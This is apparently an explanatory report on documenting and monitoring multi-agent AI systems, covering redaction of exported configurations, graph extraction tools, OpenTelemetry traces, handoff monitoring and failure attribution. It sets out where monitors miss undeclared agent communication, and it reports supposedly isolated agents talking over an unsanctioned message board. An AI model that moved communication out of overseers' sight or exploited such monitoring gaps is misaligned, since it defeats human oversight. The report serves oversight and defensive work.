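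Five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran the scenarios both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

| Where a leak appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

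Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final output but increased leaks across the system as a whole. All five models leaked more in messages than in final outputs, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28.1% against 3.3%) to Mistral Large (96.2% against 47.5%).

In 41.7% of runs, a leak occurred inside the system but the final output was clean. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as the share of violations that output-only audits miss, but it is a share of all runs. Among runs with a leak somewhere, output-only audits would miss about 61%, which strengthens their point.

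Other numbers in the paper are harder to reconcile. In a separate test of four frameworks without attacks, messages between agents leaked in only 28–35% of runs. The researchers attribute the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but their breakdown shows a 69.3% rate in that experiment's attack-free runs, about the same as in the attacked ones. In a small set of tasks chosen to test defences, leaks were more common in final outputs (48%) than in internal channels (31%), the reverse of the main result. The exact rate is therefore uncertain. A "leak" here means that an agent shared more than the task needed, whether or not an outsider saw it.

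The finding still matters for exports, because a company that checks only Billing's replies to customers could conclude that its data is clean, then send a trace full of unfiltered messages from Records to an outside service. One tested defence, an output filter, cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left leaks in internal channels at 31%. In a smaller check of 100 scenarios per model, agents also passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62–86% of scenarios, and even more reached the system logs.

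Whether sharing data is a problem also depends on who receives it. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios with agents in several arrangements. The share of runs with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but disclosure to unauthorised agents that the larger arrangements had added rose from zero to as much as 52.2%. With the arrangement held fixed, leakage differed 150-fold between frameworks. An overseer can use a handoff graph to see which agents data might reach, but not to estimate how much will reach them.

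Ogundoyin and Ikram then compared blanket redaction with a filter that checks whether each recipient may have the data. Without either, 96.7% of unauthorised disclosures got through. Blanket redaction reduced this to 28.3% and the recipient-aware filter to 29.25%, but blanket redaction preserved only 20.5% of authorised disclosures, while the filter preserved 94.1%. The experiment concerned messages between agents, but the idea also applies to exports. A company can give its auditor the prompts and give its diagram software only the handoffs, instead of giving both the same heavily redacted export.

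### Allowlists and filters

With both `SecretStr` and Agent Spec's sensitive fields, the software exports every field that nobody has marked. If a developer adds a field called `backup_key` and forgets to mark it, the next export includes the key. An allowlist would keep the key out, because the company lists the fields that may leave, such as names, tools and handoffs, and the software drops all others. It would also drop a useful new field such as `second_approver` until somebody added it to the list, but an overseer can ask for a missing field, whereas the company can't take back a published key.

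Neither method helps if a secret is inside a field that the export is supposed to contain.

```json
{
  "api_key": "**********",
  "system_prompt": "Refund mistaken charges. If a refund fails, retry with key EXAMPLE-PAY-KEY."
}
```

The software masked the key field correctly, but the payment key is still readable on the next line. Developers can make the same mistake in a tool description, a handoff description or a free-form `metadata` field, and it can only be caught by scanning the text itself.

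A filter searches the text for anything that looks like a secret, and its success depends on what it looks for. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested detection methods on 1,000 pieces of traces. A search for exact marker strings found 8% of the leaks, and adding patterns for known formats, such as card numbers, raised this to 18%. The full system, which used a language model as judge, found 93.4% and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless pieces. The patterns did badly because most leaks were paraphrases, such as a sentence about diabetes treatment in place of a diagnostic code. Ogundoyin and Ikram also had trouble with detection, and misses by the detector accounted for 95.5% of the disclosures that got past their filter.

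API keys should be easier to find than medical facts, which can be paraphrased. A key works only if it is copied exactly, and many providers give their keys a recognisable prefix. A password made of ordinary words is much harder to find. A language model might catch it, but the company should run that model inside its own trusted environment so that the check doesn't expose the password.

The two methods work best in sequence. The allowlist first removes every field that doesn't need to be exported, and the filter then searches the remaining free text. If the filter finds a key, the export should stop with an error. Masking the key would clean the exported file but leave the key in the prompt, which the system sends to the model provider with every call.

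### The dispute over system prompts

AutoGen, AG2 and Agent Spec all export system prompts as plain text. Agent Spec has a mechanism for sensitive fields but doesn't apply it to `system_prompt`. OpenTelemetry leaves prompts out by default, and an A2A Agent Card has no field for them.

The argument for including prompts is that much of an agent's declared behaviour is written nowhere else. In some systems, the rule for choosing between two handoffs is a sentence in the prompt. Suppose Billing's prompt also contains the line "Offer a voucher before you mention a refund." A regulator could read every field in the company's record, all of them accurate, and still not know that Billing steers customers away from refunds.

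The argument against exporting prompts is that competitors can copy them and fraudsters can study them to find wording that gets round the rules. Developers also put things in prompts that don't belong there, such as a key or an employee's phone number, which an export can reveal.

The risk that fraudsters will exploit an exported prompt is real but easy to overstate. Users can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions, so a company shouldn't rely on keeping them secret. If refunds are safe from abuse only because nobody knows the prompt, the company needs a limit in its payment software. The commercial objection is stronger, but it applies to publishing the prompt, not to showing it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

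The prompt text should be available to people who audit the system or approve changes to it. A widely shared record can keep the versioned reference and add a hash, so an auditor can later check that the text the company produces matches what it recorded. This works only if the company keeps old versions. Exporting the template instead of the finished prompt also helps, because the finished prompt may contain a customer's name. Oracle advises against putting customers' input into system prompts at all, since the model may treat it as instructions.

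For readers who can't request the text, a reference alone is not enough, so the record should also state in plain words any rule that affects customers, including the one about vouchers.

### Redacting Billing's configuration

Suppose a developer prints everything the running system holds about Billing.

```text
 1  name: billing
 2  model: example-model-2
 3  model_key: EXAMPLE-MODEL-KEY
 4  prompt: Explain invoices and refund mistaken charges.
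 5  prompt: Offer a voucher before you mention a refund.
 6  prompt: If a refund fails, retry with key EXAMPLE-PAY-KEY.
 7  prompt: Send disputes to Priya Shah on 020 7946 0123.
 8  tools: read_invoice, issue_refund
 9  refund_server: https://pay-07.internal.example.com
10  refund_limit: lambda call: call["amount"] <= 100
11  refund_approval: person
12  conversation_id: conv-81f3
13  last_message: Tom Reed here, invoice 1042 was charged twice.
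14  last_tool_call: issue_refund(invoice_id="1042", amount=35)
```

The company wants a record that any employee involved in oversight can read.

| Line | In the export | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Unchanged | Both are part of the design |
| 3 | `secret: billing-model-key` | Shows that a key exists and what to call it |
| 4 | `prompt_ref: billing, version 15`, with a hash | Auditors can request the text |
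| 5 | The same reference, plus "offers vouchers before refunds" | The rule affects customers |
| 6 | Nothing | The key should never have been in the prompt |
| 7 | "Disputes go to the disputes team" | Readers need the route, not a personal number |
| 8 | Unchanged | Both are part of the design |
| 9 | `refund_server: payment gateway, production` | Shows where requests go without the address |
| 10 | `function: refund_limit`, its code version and "at most £100 per call" | A reader can check the summary against the code |
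| 11 | Unchanged | Overseers need it most |
| 12–14 | Nothing | They describe one conversation |

Lines 12 to 14 are still useful in a trace. The company could keep the tool's name and the £35 there, replace the invoice number and conversation identifier with keyed hashes, and store Tom Reed's message only if its rules for raw content allow it.

Line 6 takes more work than the rest. The company should revoke the payment key first, because copies may already exist in traces and at the model provider. It should then remove the private details in lines 6 and 7 from the prompt, which creates version 15. An auditor who asks about March still needs version 14, and the company can supply a copy with the key and the phone number masked. The masked copy's hash won't match the original's, so the company should record both hashes and note what it masked.

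## How can a record be extracted from code when the framework exports too little?

Billing's redacted record began as a full printout of its running configuration. Many companies have less to start from, because AutoGen's documented agent export contains no tools and AG2's contains no handoffs. The missing relations are usually still in the program's code, and researchers have built software that recovers them before deployment. This software works best for agents, tools and handoffs that developers declare in the framework's standard ways, and badly for anything determined while the program runs. The resulting graph may not show that something is missing.

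### Source code and finished objects

Static analysis examines a program's source code without running it. The analyser works out which definition each name refers to, and from that, which parts of the program could call which others. The alternative is to run only the setup code, which creates the agents, and then inspect the objects the framework built, before any model has received a message.

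Suppose the code behind the support desk includes these lines.

```python
billing = Agent(name="Billing", tools=[read_invoice, issue_refund])
records = Agent(name="Records", tools=[search_customer_records], handoffs=[billing])
triage = Agent(name="Triage", handoffs=[billing, records])

if settings["quick_refunds"]:
    records.tools.append(quick_refund)
```

`quick_refund` is a second refund function that doesn't ask for approval. An analyser that reads the source can show that the Records agent may have this tool, whatever the current setting, if it recognises this way of adding tools. Inspecting the objects shows definitely whether the agent has the tool, but only under the settings in force at the time. If quick refunds are off in the test environment and on in production, a graph made in the test environment will omit `quick_refund`, the most dangerous tool in the system.

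Object inspection works better than source analysis when values are hard to work out from the source. If a loop creates one billing agent per country, the finished objects have their final names, while the source has only one constructor call with a variable for the name. But inspection requires running the setup code, which may need keys and installed packages. Running a supplier's unreviewed code is also risky, and source analysis avoids that risk.

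### How AgentFlow builds its graph

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a static analyser for agent programs written in Python. An ordinary analyser treats `Agent(...)` as just a function call that creates an object. AgentFlow has a registry of 143 framework constructs and their meanings, so it can identify the `handoffs` argument as letting one agent transfer control to another.

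AgentFlow first searches the source code for these constructs. In the support desk, it would find the three agents and their tools. It then resolves aliases. For example, `handoffs=[billing]` contains only a variable, so AgentFlow follows the variable back to the agent named "Billing". It stores each result as a short fact, such as "Records may transfer to Billing". Finally, it builds an Agent Dependency Graph by combining the facts about each agent and then the facts that connect agents.

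The nodes of this graph are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (mainly tools), memory and control policies such as approval rules. AgentFlow distinguishes three kinds of relation between them.

| Relations | What they show | Example from the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Component | What each agent consists of | Billing has `issue_refund` |
| Control flow | What may run next, and behind which policy | Records → Billing → approval → `issue_refund` |
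| Data flow | Where information may travel | `search_customer_records` → Records → Billing → `issue_refund` |

Only the data-flow row gives information that a list of tools and handoffs would not. It shows that text from the customer database could end up in the arguments of a refund, even though the database and refund tools belong to different agents.

AgentFlow includes in its graph every handoff that the program's structure permits, because it can't predict which one a model will choose. The graph therefore contains both routes from Triage to a refund, although a given customer may take neither.

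### What AgentFlow found in 5,399 programs

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 programs from GitHub and looked for paths by which text in a prompt could influence the arguments of a sensitive tool. They found such paths in 238 programs (4.4%). In 129 of these, the tool could send something outside the system.

| Framework | Constructs AgentFlow recognises | Programs analysed | Programs with a risky path |
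|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 48 | 442 | 63 (14%) |
| Semantic Kernel | 31 | 41 | 5 (12%) |
| LangChain and LangGraph | 27 | 3,823 | 133 (3%) |
| LlamaIndex | 22 | 146 | 27 (18%) |
| CrewAI | 15 | 947 | 10 (1%) |

These rates don't show which frameworks are safer. CrewAI programs may have fewer risky paths, or AgentFlow may miss more of them because it recognises so few of CrewAI's constructs.

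The researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real but AgentFlow had overrated the danger of the tool, which was something like a calculator or a read-only database query. The path was therefore right in 98 of the 100 reports, which is encouraging for an overseer who wants the graph more than the risk rating. The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The causes included tools that the program attaches dynamically, as the last line of the support desk's code does, and custom wrappers around commands.

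AgentFlow also finds more agents than older tools do. In a sample of 60 programs it found 738, while Agent-Wiz found 284 and Agentic Radar, which failed on 29 of the programs, found 149. But the paper doesn't report how many of the graph's edges are wrong or missing, so these counts don't show that its graph is more accurate. *AgentRaft* (2026) reports 96.47% precision and 93.77% recall for a different kind of graph, which maps how tools interact. Those percentages imply 301 correct edges, 11 wrong ones and 20 missing ones.

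### One graph model for four frameworks

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) inspects finished workflow objects from four frameworks and converts them into one kind of graph, in which each step has a type, such as tool, model call, router or human.

| Framework | What Agentproof reads | How it builds the graph |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | A compiled graph | Keeps the steps and edges, and infers each step's type from its tools or name |
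| Google ADK | Agents nested in sequences, parallel groups and loops | Flattens the nesting into a single graph |
| AutoGen | A team, or a list of agents with permitted transitions | Adds an edge for each possible change of speaker |
| CrewAI | A list of tasks | Makes a step of each task and connects them by order, manager or dependency |

Because Agentproof reads AutoGen's team object, its graph has the right speaking order, unlike a diagram drawn from the exported handoffs.

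Agentproof then runs six checks on the graph:

- The start can reach every exit.
- Every step that the start can reach can itself reach an exit.
- Every step except an exit has a next step.
- Every edge out of a router is conditional.
- The graph contains a human step.
- Every tool step names its tools.

When a check fails, Agentproof usually shows a path to the fault. In one test workflow, ordinary emails reached a drafting step with no link to the sending step, so the replies would never have gone out.

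Developers can also write rules about the order of events. One sample rule requires that a deployment lead to an approval. The same rule would give a company little protection if applied to refunds, because the approval would come after the payment. By the published definition, the rule is violated only if a second refund happens before the first is approved, so a single unapproved refund would pass.

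Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 steps each. Five had structural faults and ten had no human step. The researchers planted faults, so these numbers don't show how common they are in practice. Agentproof also recovered every step and edge in 27 small test cases, but these used stand-ins for real framework objects. Nobody has measured its accuracy on programs by independent developers.

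### Faults that arrows don't show

In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) classed 783 of 861 bug reports from 13 frameworks as workflow bugs, meaning errors in how a system's steps fit together. About three quarters of these bugs don't show up in a diagram of steps and arrows. For example, two agents may write to the same shared field at once, so that one result overwrites the other.

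The APSIS analyser also reads finished objects, but its graph contains more than Agentproof's. It includes shared state, the rule for merging simultaneous writes to that state, and labels such as a step's role or whether an input is mandatory. Twelve detectors then search the graph for known patterns. One flags coordinators that have their own tools, so it could catch a case where a developer gave `issue_refund` to an agent meant only to route work to other agents.

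To test APSIS, the researchers collected 135 faulty workflows from six frameworks, each with its corrected version. A good analyser flags the faulty version but not the corrected one.

| Method | Faulty workflows flagged | Corrected workflows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser, extended to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 80% | 54% |
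| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

APSIS found 50% of the bugs when it used only its structural patterns. Results also varied by framework, from 76% for LangGraph to 92% for Langflow.

The 84% probably overstates what a company should expect, because Chen and colleagues included only bugs visible in the graph and designed the detectors from the same collection of reports. The 36 new bugs that APSIS found in 21 open-source projects are stronger evidence, because the maintainers fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three. One of these bugs, in OctoBot, could let a person's approval resume the wrong run. In a support desk with the same bug, a manager could approve a £5 refund and the system could pay out another customer's refund instead.

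### Does every refund pass a human?

The support desk uses OpenAI's SDK, which AgentFlow covers but Agentproof and APSIS don't. The company could still take the control-flow relations from AgentFlow and apply Agentproof's optional path check with a short script. With quick refunds switched off, the relations are:

```text
Triage  → Billing
Triage  → Records
Records → Billing
Records → search_customer_records
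Billing → read_invoice
Billing → approval
approval → issue_refund
```

The company wants to know whether every path from Triage to `issue_refund` passes the approval step. Listing all the paths would work here, but a graph with loops can have endlessly many. Agentproof instead removes every human step and computes what the starting point can still reach. If $G$ is the graph and $H$ the set of human steps, the check passes when

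$$\texttt{issue\_refund} \notin \text{Reach}_{G \setminus H}(\text{Triage}).$$

Without the approval step, Triage can still reach Billing, Records, `read_invoice` and `search_customer_records`. It can't reach `issue_refund`, so the check passes.

Now suppose the company turns on quick refunds, which adds an edge from Records to `quick_refund`. The check still passes because it covers only `issue_refund`. It will fail and report the path Triage → Records → `quick_refund` only after somebody adds `quick_refund` to the list of sensitive tools. The simpler check, that the graph contains a human step somewhere, is close to useless here because it passes in every case.

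The result also depends on correctly identifying human steps. For LangGraph, Agentproof looks for the word "human" in a step's name, so it would treat `manager_signoff` as a model call and raise a false alarm. It would also treat `humanise_reply`, which makes text sound friendlier, as a human step, and a refund that came after it would pass the check with no person involved. Xavier and colleagues plan to look for LangGraph's own markers for pausing a run, which are much harder to confuse.

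Even a correctly labelled approval step may not stop every refund. If its code approves refunds under £20 automatically, the graph can still show an approval step on every path. The company should therefore also try a £10 refund in a test environment.

### Where extraction fails

Four common practices cause trouble for both methods, though not always to the same degree.

| Practice | What the source shows | What the finished objects show |
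|---|---|---|
| The program creates agents during a run | The code that creates them, but perhaps not how many or with which tools | Nothing about agents that don't exist yet |
| Tools come from a server | The connection to the server | The connection, plus any tools that the setup code has already fetched |
| A model chooses the route | Every listed destination, or no clear list if the model can return any name | The same |
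| Code builds names from strings | Often only a variable | The final name, if the setup code builds it |

Routes chosen by a model can still be recorded if the developer lists the possible destinations. AgentFlow and APSIS both include every listed destination without specifying which one the model will choose. Agents created during a run are harder to handle because checks before deployment can't cover them. Xavier and colleagues recommend either checking the graph again after each such change or not allowing changes.

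Names built from strings are an old problem. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, give a short Java program that stores the name "Target" in a variable and uses it on the next line to load a class. A person can easily follow this, but the analyser they tested gave up and omitted the resulting call without warning. The researchers compared static graphs with real runs to find such gaps, then added warnings to the analysers where they give up. In programs the system hadn't seen before, the warnings covered 74–92% of the gaps. These were ordinary Java programs, but extractors for agent systems could add warnings in the same way.

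Some already handle uncertainty openly. IAL-Scan, from Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searches agent programs for loops with no effective limit. If it can't work out where a call leads, it marks the destination as unresolved and doesn't guess. APSIS makes a more cautious choice and assumes that an unresolved edge is unsafe. A metadata record could keep such an entry in this form:

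```json
{
  "from": "triage",
  "to": "unresolved",
  "reason": "the destination's name comes from a variable",
  "location": "desk.py, line 88"
}
```

An overseer who finds this entry knows which line to ask about. The path check for refunds should also fail while Triage has an unresolved handoff, because the unknown destination might be an agent that can pay out money.

### Missing arrows and unused arrows

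An extracted arrow that never appears in a trace may be the extractor's mistake or a real route that no run has taken yet. A missing arrow is always a mistake, but nobody will notice it until a run takes that route.

For permission decisions, missing arrows are the greater danger. If the graph lacks the arrow from Records to `quick_refund`, the company will approve a system that can pay out money without review. Arrows that show real but unused access are useful, because the company could probably remove that access without disrupting anyone's work.

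If monitoring software treats the graph as a list of permitted handoffs, an extra arrow is worse than a missing one, because the monitor will accept a handoff that the design never allowed. A missing arrow causes a false alarm the first time a customer takes that route, and somebody can then correct the graph. The priority is reversed for an auditor, who could wrongly rule out the route a disputed refund took if its arrow is missing. An extra arrow mostly adds work for the auditor, since the traces may show whether anybody used it.

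That time can add up. IAL-Scan's static stage produced 340 candidate loops from 6,549 projects, and 272 were false alarms, four for every real fault. Hou and colleagues then used a language model to discard weak candidates, leaving 74 reports that included all 68 real faults. That accuracy would suit most purposes, but a company can't assume its own filter will match it. It could keep the unfiltered graph for permission decisions and give its monitoring software only the arrows that someone has confirmed.

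## How do these records help people monitor a running system?

Monitoring software can compare each new trace with the record's list of confirmed handoffs and alert someone when they differ. This catches runs that depart from the design, but not mistakes agents make while following it. The comparison works only if the record and the trace use the same identifiers for agents, versions and tools, and if the trace includes handoffs.

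### Matching a trace to a record

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines how software should describe an agent's activity in a trace. Each time an agent runs, the software should create a span named `invoke_agent` followed by the agent's name. The span for Billing might have these attributes.

```json
{
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "invoke_agent",
  "gen_ai.agent.id": "billing",
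  "gen_ai.agent.name": "Billing",
  "gen_ai.agent.version": "2026-10-05",
  "gen_ai.conversation.id": "hash-7c2e"
}
```

The company's record lists an agent with the identifier `billing` and a revision dated 2026-10-05, so a script can find the design that this run should have followed. When Billing calls a tool, an `execute_tool` span contains the tool's name, which the script can look up in Billing's tool list.

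OpenTelemetry requires the version only if the application provides one, so the company has to set it. The version matters most just after a release, when old and new copies of Billing may be running at the same time. Without it, the script could compare a run of the old copy with the record for the new one and raise a false alarm.

| In the record | In the trace | How the match can fail |
|---|---|---|
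| Agent's identifier | `gen_ai.agent.id` | The framework creates a new identifier for each run |
| Agent's name | `gen_ai.agent.name` | Two departments each have an agent called "Billing" |
| Revision | `gen_ai.agent.version` | Somebody edits a prompt without changing the version |
| Tool's name | Name in the `execute_tool` span | Two servers offer tools with the same name |
| Permitted handoff | No standard attribute | The company has to infer the handoff or record it separately |

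The monitoring product Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier and an agent name, and its documentation advises developers to give every agent a unique name. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend identifiers that also distinguish individual copies of an agent. If three copies of Billing run at once, an overseer may need to know which one issued a refund. The record describes only the design the copies share, so each span needs both Billing's identifier from the record and an identifier for the copy.

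The AI software for Drupal, a system for building websites, linked related calls with its own undocumented prefixes rather than shared identifiers. Each dashboard had to interpret these prefixes separately, and one update added a prefix that no existing tool could read. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* proposes using OpenTelemetry's conversation and agent identifiers instead.

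### A standard without a handoff span

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.41 added an `invoke_workflow` span and split `invoke_agent` into two kinds, one for agents that run as remote services and one for agents in the same process. A workflow span could cover a customer's whole request, including the runs of Triage, Records and Billing. But OpenTelemetry intends workflow spans for agents that follow predefined code paths, so they only partly suit a support desk whose models choose which agent acts next.

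The conventions have also moved to a separate repository for generative AI, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, and nobody maintains the old page any more. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026. The conventions still had "Development" status in August, and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

An unstable standard can cause monitoring to fail silently. Version 1.37 of the standard replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry says software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format until somebody opts in to the new one. If Triage and Billing use different libraries, they may record the same attribute under different names, and a search for the new name would miss the agent that uses the old one. A company can guard against this by running a known test conversation after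 every upgrade and checking that all the expected spans appear.

The bigger gap is the lack of a standard handoff operation. An April 2026 copy of OpenTelemetry's conventions lists eight standard operations, including `chat`, `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, but none for handoffs. A trace that follows these conventions can therefore show that Records ran after Billing, but not that Billing passed the customer to Records.

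Some monitoring software infers handoffs from nesting, where one agent's span lies inside another's. Krishnachaitanyakc argues in *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans* that this is unreliable, because nesting shows that one agent ran during another's run but not that the outer agent deliberately delegated work to it. The proposal would label an agent run `agent` if another agent triggered it and `direct` otherwise. OpenTelemetry's maintainers had not accepted the proposal when the page was copied in April 2026. Even if they accept it, the label won't identify which agent passed on the work or distinguish a handoff from the use of an agent as a tool.

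The support desk has an easier option because OpenAI's SDK already records handoffs in its own traces. If the company sends those traces to an OpenTelemetry product, it should copy each handoff's source and destination into custom attributes.

### Two refunds, one alarm

The support desk's record permits three handoffs: Triage to Billing, Triage to Records, and Records to Billing. Suppose a trace contains these events.

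```text
14:02:07  handoff  triage → billing
14:02:31  tool     billing: read_invoice
14:02:40  handoff  billing → records
14:02:52  tool     records: search_customer_records
```

If $D$ is the set of declared handoffs and $O$ the set of observed ones, the software looks for handoffs in $O$ that are missing from $D$:

$$O \setminus D = \{(\text{Billing}, \text{Records})\}.$$

Both tool calls are in the record, so only the handoff from Billing to Records raises an alarm. If the record is up to date, the most likely cause is either an unauthorised configuration change or custom code that redirected the transfer, because a model in OpenAI's SDK can choose only among the handoffs it is given. The new handoff also creates a loop, because Records can hand the customer back to Billing, and the two agents could mistakenly repeat this indefinitely.

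The reverse difference, $D \setminus O$, contains the two permitted handoffs that this run didn't use. That is normal for a single conversation.

Suppose two customers are called Tom Reed. Triage sends one of them to Records, which searches by name and finds the other customer's account. Records hands off to Billing, a person approves a refund that looks ordinary, and the money goes to the wrong Tom Reed. Every handoff and tool call is in the record, so $O \setminus D$ is empty and the software raises no alarm.

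To catch this, the software would have to compare the customer who logged in with the customer on the refunded invoice. Neither identity belongs in a record of the design, but the trace could contain a keyed hash of each.

### What observed graphs miss

Many monitoring products draw a handoff graph from traces, but the graph can contain only what somebody has instrumented. MuleSoft's *Agent Visualizer Components* describes a display with dashed lines for declared links and solid lines for links with recorded traffic. A solid line appears between two agents only if the calling agent's outgoing traffic passes through a managed gateway. If Billing had no such gateway, its undeclared call to Records wouldn't appear. A dashed line can therefore mean either that the two agents never communicated or that nobody was measuring their traffic.

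MuleSoft's display of tool use has a similar limit, as it covers only approved tools that an agent has called during the chosen period. Overseers need another source to find powerful tools that no agent has used yet or calls to unapproved tools.

Orq.ai's monitoring product produces its graphs in two ways, according to *Agent Graphs*. For LangGraph, it uses a graph that is already attached to the trace. For OpenAI's SDK, AutoGen and CrewAI, it builds the graph by turning every span into a point and every parent-child link into an arrow. With the second method, if a program runs Billing and Records one after the other under a common parent, the graph has an arrow from the parent to each of them but none between them, so an overseer could easily conclude that no handoff took place.

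tianpan.co's *The Distributed Trace That Goes Dark at the Agent Handoff* (2026) explains that a trace can also break in two, even within one program, if the framework clears the trace's context between agents or the receiving agent's code starts a new trace. The first half ends with Billing, the second begins with Records, and neither contains the handoff. The metadata record names Triage as the entry agent, so if a trace begins with any other agent, it is probably a fragment, or somebody has reached that agent by a route outside the design.

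Agents can also communicate without handoffs. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated over an unsanctioned message board. At the support desk, agents could communicate through a shared customer file if they could write to it. For example, Billing could leave a note that Records reads an hour later. Reid and colleagues recommend that overseers have a graph of how information flows between agents. For the graph to include the shared file, the company would have to record reads and writes as well as handoffs.

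### Handoffs written for people

Even a complete trace can be hard for a person to follow, because the reasons for a decision may be spread across several agents' contexts. Reid and colleagues propose wrapping each handoff in a human-readable schema that includes the objective, the sender, the receiver, the delegated task and the relevant context. The handoff that led to the wrong refund might look like this.

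```json
{
  "objective": "Correct a duplicate charge",
  "sender": "records",
  "receiver": "billing",
  "delegated_task": "Refund invoice 1042",
  "context": "Customer matched by name only"
}
```

The handoff itself is permitted, but a reviewer who reads the last line has a reason to stop the refund.

That depends on the line being there. Software can fill in the sender and receiver reliably, but a model would probably write the other three fields and could leave out the weak match. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a way to test for this kind of loss. A reviewer with the full policy identifies a missing approval, a generator writes a structured handoff, and a separate model chooses an action based on that handoff, without seeing the policy. The company could use the same test to check whether the handoff from Records to Billing preserves the rule "verify the account before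 a refund".

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter format for engineering work. Its handoff record contains references to the task, context, evidence and decisions, and a list of unresolved items. Messages can't alter the facts they refer to, and the receiving agent must recheck the evidence before it acts. For the refund, a reference would lead to the search result that matched Tom Reed, so a reviewer could see the mistake even if the model's summary left it out. A list of references is slower to read than a short summary, so the company may want to keep both.

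Reid and colleagues also propose testing whether people understand what they are overseeing. The company would regularly pick completed runs and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where somebody could have intervened. It would measure how accurate the reconstructions are, how long reviewers take to understand each run, how many handoffs they miss and how confident they are. Confidence matters because reviewers who are confident but wrong are unlikely to ask for help.

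The proposal recommends this test but gives no results, so it is still only a plausible guess that the handoff schema helps human reviewers. Related experiments have mostly tested whether another model can continue the work, and a format that helps a model finish a refund may not help a person notice that the refund is wrong. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) gives six models either recent transcripts or structured notes of the same length. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compares raw traces, summaries, structured notes and no notes in 2,172 runs in which one coding agent takes over from another.

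Reviewers also have to keep up with the live system. Reid and colleagues warn that people start approving requests by reflex when there are too many, and they recommend limiting each reviewer's workload. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, a company can insert known errors into the approval queue and compare how many of the errors reviewers catch at normal speed with how many they catch when they have enough time. If they catch a refund to the wrong account only when they have enough time, the company needs more reviewers or fewer requests, and better records probably won't be enough.

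### Which agent made the mistake?

Once a customer reports a wrong refund, somebody has to find out where the run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the Tom Reed case, that is probably the search by name, although the money moved several steps later.

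Three experts labelled the agent and the exact step responsible for each failure. They spent a total of 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels, and they settled the uncertain cases by discussion. Language models then tried to identify the same agents and steps from the logs. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step.

Newer models do much better on short traces. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on Who&When.

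| Traces | Average length | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated systems | 9 steps | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Hand-built system | 29 steps | 57–82% | 25–39% |

These results are accurate enough to suggest where an investigator should look first, but not to assign blame. They also come from few traces. Judging by the percentages, the test included only 28 of the longer ones, so Opus 4.8 found the step in just one more trace than Opus 5 (39% against 36%).

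Models may also contain more information about a failure than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open-weight models. On the short traces, the best prompting method for Qwen 7B found the right step 14% of the time, while a classifier using the same model's activations found it 48% of the time. A company could try this only with a model whose internals it can access, and it would need labelled failures to train the classifier.

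An overseer who is given only a step number still has to work out what went wrong at that step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore asks models for the reason behind each failure and the action the agent should have taken. GPT-5.1 scores these explanations against human ones, and the models ranked in much the same order when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring. Agreement between model judges doesn't show that a human overseer would find the explanations useful, but she can at least check them against the trace.

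### How much does metadata add?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They ran three agent systems on 380 tasks and collected the 220 failures into a benchmark called TraceElephant. Each trace includes every agent's inputs and outputs, along with metadata that covers the task, the list of agents, their prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. They then removed parts of this information and measured how often a model-based analyst correctly identified the agent and step responsible for the failure.

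| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

When the trace included inputs, metadata improved accuracy by 9 percentage points for the agent and 7 for the step. Without inputs, it improved both by only 2 points, or about four traces. Knowing what Billing is supposed to do seems to help mainly when the analyst can also see what Billing received. Even a detailed record may therefore have little diagnostic value if a company logs only its agents' replies.

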